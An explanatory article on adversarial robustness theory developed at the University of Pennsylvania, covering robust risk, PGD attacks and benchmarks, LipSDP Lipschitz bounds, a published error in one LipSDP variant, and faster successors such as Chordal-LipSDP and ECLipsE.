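# Robustness theory from the University of Pennsylvania: Lipschitz bounds, constrained learning and probabilistic robustness

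## What is adversarial robustness, and who worked on its theory at Penn?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. In the best-known cases, which come from image recognition, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a horse, but labels it a truck after an adversary shifts the colour values of the pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Since 2019, Hamed Hassani, George Pappas and their colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania have built a mathematical theory of how models can withstand such changes, what trade-offs this involves, and how to train for it.

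### Risk and robust risk

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a probability for each of several classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in much of this research, each input has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The ten classes include ship, frog and truck.

A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly the classifier does on an input x whose true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.11; at 0.1 it is about 2.3. Ordinary training looks for the network weights θ that make the average loss small over the distribution from which the data come. That average is the clean risk:

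clean risk = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Nothing in this formula concerns inputs that lie close to x but never occur in the data. To bring them in, one first has to say which changes the adversary may make. The perturbation set Δ usually contains every vector δ whose norm is at most ε. With the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. With the ℓ∞ norm it limits the largest change to any single number. The customary setting for CIFAR-10 is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, so that each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most 8. The robust risk is then the expected loss when every input receives the worst perturbation in Δ:

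robust risk = E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

The maximum sits inside the average, so the adversary sees each image and chooses a separate perturbation for it. Training for robustness means choosing θ to minimize this quantity, which gives a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues noted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their paper made the formulation standard for neural networks.

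### A worked example

For a linear classifier, one can compute the inner maximum by hand. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the classifier predicts +1 when w·x + b is positive. The margin of an example x with label y is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right.

A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at least −‖w‖‖δ‖, which is at least −ε‖w‖ if δ has ℓ2 length at most ε. The perturbation δ = −yεw/‖w‖, which points straight at the decision boundary, changes the margin by exactly −ε‖w‖, so the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖.

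Now let w = (3, 4), b = −4, x = (1, 0.5) and y = +1. The margin is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the prediction is correct. The length of w is 5, so an adversary with ε = 0.3 can lower the margin by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, using δ = (−0.18, −0.24). The new input is (0.82, 0.26) and its score is 2.46 + 1.04 − 4 = −0.5, so the predicted label flips. If ε were below 1/5, no perturbation could flip it, and we can know this without trying any attacks.

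High dimension makes the problem worse because an adversary can make many small changes that all shift a classifier's score in the same direction. Suppose a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each equal to plus or minus 0.01. An adversary who changes every colour value by 8/255 in the harmful direction shifts the score by about 0.96. If the signs of the changes were random, the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times less. This is why a network that withstands random noise may still fail under attack.

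### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

In a deep network the harmful direction varies from point to point, and no formula gives the worst δ. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the notation of Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, one of the central Penn papers, it repeats the update

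δ ← Π[ δ + η · sign(∇ℓ(f(x + δ), y)) ]

where the gradient is taken with respect to δ, η is a step size and Π is projection onto Δ. For the ℓ∞ setting it runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting perturbation δ inside Δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, that is, how the loss responds to a small change in each of the 3,072 numbers.
3. Move each number by η in the direction that raises the loss. A common step is 2/255.
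4. Project: wherever the total change now exceeds 8/255, cut it back to 8/255.
5. Repeat from step 2, ten times or more.

(The loss goes up, so "ascent" would be the better word; the name comes from treating the attack as descent on the negative loss.)

In adversarial training, this attack perturbs each batch of images, and the optimizer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that an iteration with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

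Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD comes near the true maximum loss by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the runs ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against PGD.

### How researchers measure robustness

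Although those losses cluster, every run may have missed a worse perturbation. A model is empirically robust on an image if no attack tried so far has changed its prediction, and certifiably robust if there is a proof that no perturbation in Δ can. The bound ε < 1/5 in the linear example is such a proof, called a certificate. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench* (2020) that computing exact robust accuracy for ℓp perturbation sets is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. In practice, therefore, attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound, and the two can be far apart.

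A weak attack gives a loose upper bound on robustness, and for years many of these bounds were loose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced part of the problem to PGD. Its fixed step size doesn't suit every model. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, can also fail. When a network gives the true label a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's raw outputs by a large constant produces this effect without changing any prediction, so a model may look robust merely because its outputs are large.

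Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that shrink their step size when progress stalls, and one of them uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, and for 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower than reported.

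RobustBench, a public leaderboard, grew out of this. Croce and colleagues test every submitted model with AutoAttack and record any stronger result from other attacks in a separate column. They exclude models that have zero gradients, solve an optimization problem to classify each input, or make random choices, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust.

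The highest AutoAttack accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at ε = 8/255 was 75.28% in July 2026, according to Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026). The model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, so AutoAttack causes it to misclassify about 18 more images in every hundred. None of the 98 models that Bunzel counted is newer than 2024. *MeanSparse*, by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), set the record by taking the 73.71% model of Bartoldson and colleagues and adding an operation that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. That operation has zero gradient near the average, so gradient-based attacks may underperform against it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the Bartoldson model first.

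Some papers report higher figures outside the leaderboard's rules. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report 76.11% under a version of AutoAttack for randomized models. Their classifier adds fresh noise to every input, and small trained modules make its gradients point in almost unrelated directions from one noise draw to the next, so an attacker must average many draws to find a useful direction. Without a final filtering step, the model scores 69.99%. Turning off the noise at test time lowers this to 37.38%, below the 46.99% of the plain adversarially trained network they started from, so nearly all of the gain depends on the noise. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, obtained 74.32% with a related method and 73.00% once the attack accounted for the randomness. They suspect that hidden gradients explain part of the improvement against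 larger perturbations.

Scale alone looks unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training and predict that accuracy on attacked images will plateau near 90%. From a small human study, they estimate that people also plateau near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer look like their original label. Matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model. This accuracy also measures only robustness to small norm-bounded changes, which Croce and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient, since a real-world adversary may rotate an image or change its lighting.

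### Three difficulties

The Penn papers start from problems that this record makes plain.

Worst-case perturbations are hard to find because the loss of a deep network, as a function of δ, has many separate peaks, and PGD may stop on a low one. Robey and colleagues add that training a network involves adjusting millions of weights, and problems with so many parameters tend to have good solutions that are easy to find. The search for a perturbation lacks this advantage because it has only as many variables as the image has numbers. If the attack is weak, the network trains on examples that are too easy, and the test then overstates its robustness.

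Robustness also seems to reduce accuracy. The 98 models in Bunzel's count average 87.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. Some of that gap reflects weaker architectures, but the robust models still average 7.6 points below ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. These figures cannot show whether the loss is mathematically unavoidable or results from current methods.

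The usual way to recover lost accuracy is to minimize the clean loss plus a weighted robustness term. Such penalty methods often work, but the weight guarantees nothing about either term, because statistical learning theory bounds the error of their sum on new data. With a weight of 1, a total of 0.6 may consist of a clean loss of 0.1 and a robustness term of 0.5, or the reverse. A user who needs the clean loss to stay below 0.2 can only try one weight after another, and the right weight varies from task to task. Robey and colleagues propose stating the requirement directly, as a constraint on the clean loss.

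### The people and the papers

The researchers came to these problems from different fields. Pappas is a control theorist, and control engineers had long used convex optimization to bound the behaviour of systems with uncertain parts. Hassani's background is in information theory and optimization, and Edgar Dobriban is a statistician. Alejandro Ribeiro and Luiz Chamon worked on learning under constraints. Chamon did his doctorate with Ribeiro at Penn and was at Berkeley by 2021. Mahyar Fazlyab was a postdoctoral researcher in the group.

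Alexander Robey connects most of them. Hassani and Pappas supervised Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), which collects ten papers in three parts, on small perturbations, shifts in the data, and jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a language model give answers it was trained to refuse. In the acknowledgements, Robey also thanks four of the people who built RobustBench, including Croce and Andriushchenko, as collaborators. The chapters don't include the early work on Lipschitz constants and on exact tradeoffs, although Robey co-authored papers on both.

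The main papers appeared in this order:

- 2019: Fazlyab, Robey, Hassani, Manfred Morari and Pappas publish LipSDP, a method for bounding how sharply a network's output can change.
- 2020: Hassani, with Adel Javanmard and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi, derives exact tradeoffs between accuracy and robustness in linear regression; Dobriban, Hassani, David Hong and Robey do so for classification. Chamon and Ribeiro publish their theory of constrained learning, and Robey, Hassani and Pappas a method for natural changes such as weather and lighting.
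- 2021: Robey, Chamon, Pappas, Hassani and Ribeiro write robust training as a problem with infinitely many constraints.
- 2022: The same authors without Ribeiro propose probabilistic robustness, which asks for correct answers on most perturbations. Hassani and Javanmard study how the number of parameters affects robustness.
- 2023: Robey, Fabian Latorre, Pappas, Hassani and Volkan Cevher criticize the loss that adversarial training maximizes. That October the group turns to language models, with an automated jailbreak called PAIR and a defense called SmoothLLM.
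- 2024: Researchers from Penn and the RobustBench team release JailbreakBench, a leaderboard for attacks on language models and defenses against them.

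## How can the sensitivity of a neural network be bounded?

A certificate has to cover every perturbation in Δ, including those that no attack has tried. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) derives one from the network's Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. If L is 10, moving any input by a distance of 0.1 in any direction moves the output by at most 1.

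### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Let f(x) now be the vector of raw scores that the network gives to the classes, before it converts them to probabilities, and let class i have the highest score at x. An adversary who wants class j instead must close the gap between the two scores. A perturbation δ moves the score vector by a distance of at most L‖δ‖. The adversary gains most if the whole movement goes into lowering score i and raising score j by equal amounts, L‖δ‖/√2 each, so the gap shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

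‖δ‖ < (smallest score gap) / (√2·L)

where the smallest gap is the one between the top score and the runner-up. With scores of 6 and 3 and L = 10, the radius is about 0.21. In the linear example of the previous section a single score decided between two classes, so the √2 drops out. There L = ‖w‖ = 5 and the margin was 1, which gives the radius of 1/5 found before.

This formula still gives a valid certificate if L is replaced by any upper bound on L, but a number smaller than L gives no guarantee. The radius is inversely proportional to the bound, so a bound of 2L halves it.

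These distances are ℓ2 lengths, but much of the field measures perturbations in ℓ∞. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) points out that converting between the two introduces a factor of the square root of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that factor is about 55. The usual ℓ∞ set with ε = 8/255 contains perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 1.74, so this certificate covers the set only if the score gap at the image exceeds about 2.5 times L. The bound is also global, so it must hold even for inputs that look nothing like photographs.

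### Multiplying the layers

Computing L exactly is infeasible for large networks. Most of the work discussed here uses the ReLU activation, relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) report in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that computing L is NP-hard for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and that with two hidden layers even approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard.

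That leaves upper bounds, and the easiest one multiplies the layers. A linear layer x ↦ Wx + b stretches distances by at most the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest singular value of W. The bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another. ReLU never stretches a distance. When functions follow one another their stretching factors multiply at worst, a rule that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove in their survey. A network with weight matrices W⁰ to W^ℓ therefore has

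L ≤ ‖W⁰‖ · ‖W¹‖ · … · ‖W^ℓ‖

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid bound and quick to compute, but it is usually too large. This is because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the direction the next layer stretches most, and the activations may block a change entirely. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case: y = relu(1000x) followed by z = relu(−1000y). The product is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0.

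Estimates of how loose the product is in practice vary widely. Kuang and colleagues quote factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰, with the largest coming from a hundred-layer network with random weights in the paper by Fazlyab and colleagues. Kuang and colleagues' own three-layer network, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, has a product of 26.78, while a later method related to Penn's bounds L by 17.88. The excess can be this modest for small trained networks, but it compounds with every layer.

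### Turning an activation into an inequality

The Penn method, LipSDP, ignores the exact shape of the activation function and uses only bounds on its slope. For both ReLU and the smooth activation tanh, a straight line through any two points on the curve has a slope between 0 and 1. Fazlyab and colleagues call a function slope-restricted if these slopes always lie between two numbers α and β.

Suppose a neuron's input changes by u and its output by v. Slope restriction means that v lies between αu and βu, so the two differences v − αu and v − βu never have the same sign:

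(v − αu)(v − βu) ≤ 0

For ReLU this becomes v(u − v) ≥ 0, which means that the output moves in the same direction as the input, and no farther. Control theorists call this an incremental quadratic constraint, where "incremental" means that it applies to changes rather than values.

Some activations used in deep learning are not slope-restricted, although Fazlyab and colleagues wrote that all of them are. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) lists exceptions such as GroupSort, which sorts groups of neurons by value, and derives separate constraints for them. Fazlyab and colleagues also set β, the maximum slope, to 1 for the sigmoid activation, whose steepest slope is 1/4. With one hidden layer, using 1 gives a valid bound that is four times larger than necessary.

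The quadratic form is useful because the Lipschitz property is also a quadratic inequality, in which the squared length of the output change is at most L² times the squared length of the input change. We then need to check whether the neurons' inequalities together imply this one.

### One hidden layer

Take a ReLU network f(x) = W¹ relu(W⁰x + b⁰) + b¹. An input change δ changes the inputs of the hidden neurons by u = W⁰δ. Their outputs change by some vector v, and the final output changes by W¹v. For every neuron i we know that vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0. Give each of these inequalities a weight 2λᵢ with λᵢ ≥ 0, add them up, and look for weights such that

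‖W¹v‖² − L²‖δ‖² + Σ 2λᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ 0 for all δ and v

If such weights exist, L is a valid bound. For any change the network can produce, the sum at the end is zero or positive, so the first two terms together must be zero or negative. Hence ‖W¹v‖² ≤ L²‖δ‖². This condition is stricter than necessary, because the inequality has to hold for every pair of vectors δ and v, including pairs that this network never produces. The resulting bound may therefore be larger than it needs to be.

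The left-hand side is a quadratic function of δ and v, so a symmetric matrix describes it. Put the weights λᵢ on the diagonal of a matrix T. The condition becomes (with a semicolon marking a new row)

M(L², T) = [ −L²I , W⁰ᵀT ; TW⁰ , W¹ᵀW¹ − 2T ] ⪯ 0

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. For general slopes, the off-diagonal blocks carry a factor α + β and the top left block gains the term −2αβW⁰ᵀTW⁰. The unknowns L² and T enter M only linearly. Finding the smallest L² is therefore a semidefinite program, and a standard solver can find its global minimum.

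### A worked example

The function f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x) is 0 for x ≤ −1, rises with slope 1 until x = 0, and then stays at 1, so L = 1. As a network, it has two hidden neurons, with W⁰ = (1, 1) as a column and W¹ = (1, −1) as a row. Each has norm √2, so the norm product is 2.

For LipSDP, set both weights to 1, so that T = I. Both neurons receive the same input change δ. The left-hand side of the condition is

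(v₁ − v₂)² − L²δ² + 2v₁(δ − v₁) + 2v₂(δ − v₂)

With L² = 1 this simplifies to −(δ − v₁ − v₂)², which is never positive, so LipSDP proves L ≤ 1, the exact answer. No smaller value of L works, because at δ = 1, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0 the two neuron terms are zero whatever their weights, leaving 1 − L², which is positive if L is below 1.

The norm product does not account for the two neurons partly cancelling. It multiplies a stretch of √2 in the first layer, which happens only when both neurons respond fully, by a stretch of √2 in the second, which happens only when the neurons move in opposite directions. ReLU neurons that receive the same change cannot do both, and the inequality v(u − v) ≥ 0 expresses this.

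### Many layers and three variants

With ℓ hidden layers, the sum of weighted inequalities runs over the neurons of every layer. The input change of a neuron in the second hidden layer is a weighted sum of output changes in the first, and so on up the network. Fazlyab and colleagues stack δ and all the output changes into one long vector and use two matrices, A and B, to pick out the changes entering and leaving the activations:

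M(L², T) = [A ; B]ᵀ [ −2αβT , (α + β)T ; (α + β)T , −2T ] [A ; B] + diag(−L²I, 0, …, 0, W^ℓᵀW^ℓ) ⪯ 0

The last term contains only the input and the final output. The method does not assign a separate constant to each layer, so it avoids the losses that build up in the norm product. But the matrix has a row for every input value and every hidden neuron. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the matrix for a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons has 1,284 rows.

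Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions, which differ in how many free weights T has. LipSDP-Neuron gives each neuron its own weight, as in the derivation above. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per layer. LipSDP-Network adds a weight λᵢⱼ for every pair of neurons, meant to exploit the fact that all neurons apply the same activation. Each pair adds λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ to T, where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The counts below exclude L².

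| Variant | Form of T | Variables for n neurons in ℓ layers | Five layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | diagonal plus a term for each pair | n(n + 1)/2 | 125,250 |
| Neuron | diagonal | n | 500 |
| Layer | diagonal, constant within each layer | ℓ | 5 |

LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer can give different bounds when neurons have different scales. In the example, multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, because relu(10z) = 10 relu(z). The weights become W⁰ = (10, 1) and W¹ = (0.1, −1), and the norm product rises from 2 to 10.1. LipSDP-Layer's bound rises from 1 to 5.05. LipSDP-Neuron still gives 1, because it can compensate by lowering the weight it assigns to the first neuron to 0.01.

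Kuang and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of semidefinite programming comes from this kind of rescaling. On their MNIST network, they searched for the neuron scaling that minimized the plain norm product. This lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, more than half of the way to the 17.88 that semidefinite programming reached in almost five minutes.

### The error in the Network variant

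LipSDP-Network, which Fazlyab and colleagues presented as their most accurate version, doesn't give a valid bound. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample.

The worked example is enough to see it. Set both single-neuron weights to zero and keep only the pair term with weight 1, so that T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ. For a pair, the supposed inequality is

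2(v₁ − v₂)((u₁ − u₂) − (v₁ − v₂)) ≥ 0

Both neurons receive the same change, so u₁ − u₂ = 0 and the left-hand side is −2(v₁ − v₂)². The full condition then reads

(v₁ − v₂)² − L²δ² − 2(v₁ − v₂)² = −(v₁ − v₂)² − L²δ² ≤ 0

This holds for every positive L, so LipSDP-Network would "certify" a constant arbitrarily near 0 for a function that rises with slope 1. Pauli and colleagues used a network of the same design with two tanh neurons, which approximates the cosine between −π/2 and π/2 to within 0.0843. Its true constant is about 1, but the same T again allows any positive L.

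The error is in Lemma 1 of the original paper, which states that the pair inequality always holds. When x moves from −1 to 0 in the worked example, the first neuron's output rises from 0 to 1 and the second's stays at 0, so the left-hand side is −2. Pauli and colleagues tested the lemma directly with ReLU, using neuron inputs of (0, 1) and (−1.5, 0). They report a value of −2, but the correct value is −3, because the input changes are 1.5 and 1, the output changes are 0 and 1, and 2·(−1)·(0.5 + 1) = −3. Their conclusion still holds, since any negative value disproves the lemma.

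The proof goes wrong when it moves from values to changes in values. The proof is correct that, at one fixed input, two neurons with inputs z₁ and z₂ apply the same function φ, so both points lie on a single curve and the line between them has a slope between α and β. For changes, it replaces φ at each neuron with a shifted function, φ(zᵢ + t) − φ(zᵢ), which gives the output change for an input change t, and then applies the same result. But the shifted functions are the same only if the neurons start from the same input. In the example at x = −1, the first neuron starts at 0 and its shifted function is relu(t), while the second starts at −1 and its shifted function is relu(t − 1). At t = 1, these functions return 1 and 0. The two points lie on different curves, with one point directly above the other, so the slope restriction does not apply to the line between them.

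This comparison never arises when T is diagonal. Each term then compares a neuron's change (uᵢ, vᵢ) with no change, (0, 0), and both points lie on that neuron's own shifted curve. The Neuron and Layer variants are therefore sound, and so are the two main theorems once T is restricted to diagonal matrices.

The error also undermines one piece of evidence in the original paper. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that bounds from the full set of pair terms almost coincided with a simple lower bound on L, and took this as a sign of accuracy. Adding a false inequality can only lower the computed number, so its closeness to a lower bound doesn't show that it is accurate. Later authors have mostly avoided the problem by using the diagonal form. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restates the theorem that way and mentions the counterexamples.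 Luo and colleagues present a diagonal T as if it were in the original lemma, without mentioning the correction.

### How much tighter could a valid bound be?

Inequalities that link different neurons do exist. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, prove, for example, that any two ReLU neurons satisfy

(u₁ − u₂)² + 2v₁v₂ ≥ 0

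If both inputs change by the same amount, this only prevents the outputs from moving in opposite directions, whereas the false lemma required them to move by equal amounts.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues also characterize every incremental quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. On a network with three hidden neurons, the diagonal form of LipSDP gave a bound of 1.2528. Adding pair inequalities like the one above didn't improve it, but using the complete set of constraints lowered it to 1.1817. The largest ratio they found among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the bound is exact to four decimals. However, the complete set involves 4ⁿ conditions for n neurons, which is 64 in this example and would be about 10³⁰¹ for five hundred neurons.

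*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) studies the "formal" Lipschitz constant, which is the largest slope a network could have if each neuron could switch on or off independently of the others. For networks with one hidden layer and a single output, it shows that Penn's LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of a semidefinite program that approximates this constant within a factor of √(π/2), about 1.25, so LipSDP-Neuron has the same guarantee. Earlier hardness results imply that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP.

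The formal constant may itself be far above the true one, because LipSDP doesn't use the biases, and these affect which neurons can be active together. With both biases set to 0, the function in the worked example becomes relu(x) − relu(x), which is 0 everywhere, but LipSDP still gives 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that for ReLU and tanh networks with one hidden layer, changing only the biases can move the true constant from 0 to a value proportional to the number of neurons. They add that in deeper networks such losses can multiply from layer to layer.

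### Experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues compared their bounds with those from two other methods on networks with five hidden layers, each more than 97% accurate on MNIST. CPLip, by Combettes and Pesquet, also uses properties of the activations, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of layers. SeqLip, by Virmaux and Scaman, corrects the norm product by measuring how well the most stretched directions of neighbouring layers line up. Its greedy search may return a value below L, so the result isn't a certified bound. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than both. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) still describes semidefinite methods as giving the tightest ℓ2 bounds available in polynomial time.

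The original paper goes further and states that its MNIST bounds nearly equal the true constants. It infers this from the lower bound ‖W^ℓ⋯W⁰‖, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. This is the slope the network would have if every neuron were active at once, which may never happen. For the network relu(−1000 relu(1000x)), the norm is a million but the true constant is 0. The norm is still a lower bound on the formal constant, so the comparison does show that LipSDP-Neuron came close to the best that any method can do without using the biases.

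In the same paper, Fazlyab and colleagues measured how training affects L. They trained networks with one hidden layer in the ordinary way, with PGD-based adversarial training, and with Kolter and Wong's linear programming method. All the networks reached at least 95% accuracy, and both robust methods produced lower Lipschitz bounds than ordinary training. As the ε used in training increased, both accuracy and the Lipschitz bound tended to drop. Networks with leaky ReLU, which lets through a fraction of each negative input, had larger bounds than ReLU networks of the same shape and accuracy.

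A lower L is weak evidence of robustness by itself. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten cuts L tenfold without changing any prediction, but it also cuts the gaps between scores tenfold, so the certified radius stays the same. A better test uses the gap and L together. Fazlyab and colleagues used both to compute a certified ℓ∞ radius around each correctly classified test image for networks with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 20 neurons. They obtained nontrivial radii for the robustly trained networks.

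Pauli and colleagues put the corrected bound into the training objective. Their network had 50 hidden tanh neurons and took MNIST images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. Ordinary training gave a Lipschitz bound of 96.6 and an accuracy of 96.65%. Penalizing the LipSDP bound lowered it to 8.74, with 96.45% accuracy. The usual penalty on large weights gave a similar bound, 9.49, but reduced accuracy much further, to 90.58%. Training with the LipSDP penalty took 43 minutes instead of one. The robustness tests used random noise, not attacks, and the method's advantage appeared only when the noise was weak.

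Run time is the main practical obstacle. On a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory, LipSDP-Neuron needed about 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000, so six times as many neurons took 141 times as long. LipSDP-Layer needed 3 seconds and 8 minutes for the same networks. To handle deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split them into blocks of a few layers, bounded each block separately and multiplied the results. The composition rule makes this valid, and the blocks can run in parallel, but each split brings back some of the looseness of the norm product. Their largest test network had 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, or 50,000 neurons. With five-layer blocks, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 4.

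## How large a network can these bounds handle, and what are they used for?

LipSDP's matrix grows with the number of neurons. For a network with 50,000 hidden neurons, it has about 2.5 billion entries, which at eight bytes each would take 20 gigabytes of memory, more than the 16 gigabytes on the machine that Fazlyab and colleagues used. Solving time is usually the tighter limit, because a standard solver improves its answer in steps and has to factorize large matrices at each one. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) timed LipSDP-Neuron on random networks with 40 neurons per layer. It took 7 seconds for ten layers and 98 seconds for 25. These times grow roughly with the cube of the depth, so doubling the depth takes about eight times as long, although Xu and Sivaranjani call the growth exponential.

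### Splitting the matrix without loss

Most of the matrix is zero. Each neuron's inequality relates its output to the outputs of the previous layer, so no entry links layers two or more apart. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use these zeros to replace the one large constraint with several small ones.

A matrix with three rows shows the principle (semicolons again mark new rows):

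[ 1 , 1 , 0 ; 1 , c , 1 ; 0 , 1 , 1 ]

The zeros in the corners mean that no term contains both the first and third variables. The matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when c can be split into c′ + c″ such that neither [ 1 , 1 ; 1 , c′ ] nor [ c″ , 1 ; 1 , 1 ] has one. Each part must be at least 1, so c must be at least 2. Checking the full matrix directly gives the same condition.

This works for any matrix whose pattern of nonzero entries is chordal. The pattern can be drawn as a graph with a point for each row and a line between two points if their shared entry may be nonzero. It is chordal if every loop of four or more points has a line between two points that are not neighbours in the loop. Xue and colleagues prove that LipSDP's matrix has this property and that each small constraint covers two neighbouring layers. For the MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, one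 constraint of 1,284 rows becomes one of 884 rows, including 784 for the pixels, and four of 200 rows. Their method, Chordal-LipSDP, has the same optimum as LipSDP and so returns the same bound.

Xue and colleagues tested Chordal-LipSDP on 50 random networks with 5 to 50 layers of 10 to 50 neurons. It was much faster on networks deeper than about 20 layers. With ten layers or fewer it often had no advantage, because the solver must also make the small matrices add up to the large one. It also needs more memory than LipSDP.

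The paper's second reported gain depends on the false lemma. A parameter τ adds pair terms between neurons that lie close together in the stacked list, as in LipSDP-Network, and raising τ lowered the estimates by a factor of ten or more. But according to a footnote added after publication, only τ = 0 certifies the Lipschitz constant in general. The decomposition and its speed at τ = 0 are unaffected.

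### Passing a matrix from layer to layer

Chordal-LipSDP still solves for all layers together, whereas ECLipsE (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) goes through the network once, one layer at a time.

Let v be the change in the outputs of hidden layer k when the input changes by δ. The method carries forward a matrix Mₖ for which

vᵀMₖv ≤ ‖δ‖²

This inequality confines v to an ellipsoid, which can be long in some directions and short in others. The norm product keeps only a single radius. At the input v = δ, so M₀ is the identity. To get from layer k − 1 to layer k, take the neurons' weighted inequalities from LipSDP, with their weights on the diagonal of Tₖ, and complete the square. The result is

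Mₖ = 2Tₖ − TₖWᵏ⁻¹(Mₖ₋₁)⁻¹(Wᵏ⁻¹)ᵀTₖ

Any Tₖ that keeps Mₖ positive definite is allowed. After the last hidden layer, L² is at most the largest eigenvalue of W^ℓ(M_ℓ)⁻¹(W^ℓ)ᵀ.

ECLipsE makes the remaining choice, Tₖ, by solving a small semidefinite program at each layer, so that the ellipsoid is short in the directions that the next weight matrix stretches most. ECLipsE-Fast avoids solving these programs by setting every weight in Tₖ to 1/σ, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of Wᵏ⁻¹(Mₖ₋₁)⁻¹(Wᵏ⁻¹)ᵀ.

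The function relu(x + 1) − relu(x) from the previous section has a norm product of 2 and a true Lipschitz constant of 1. ECLipsE-Fast sets both weights to 1/2 and obtains L ≤ √2, about 1.41. Because the network has only one hidden layer, ECLipsE's small program is the same as the full LipSDP program, and it gives the exact constant, 1.

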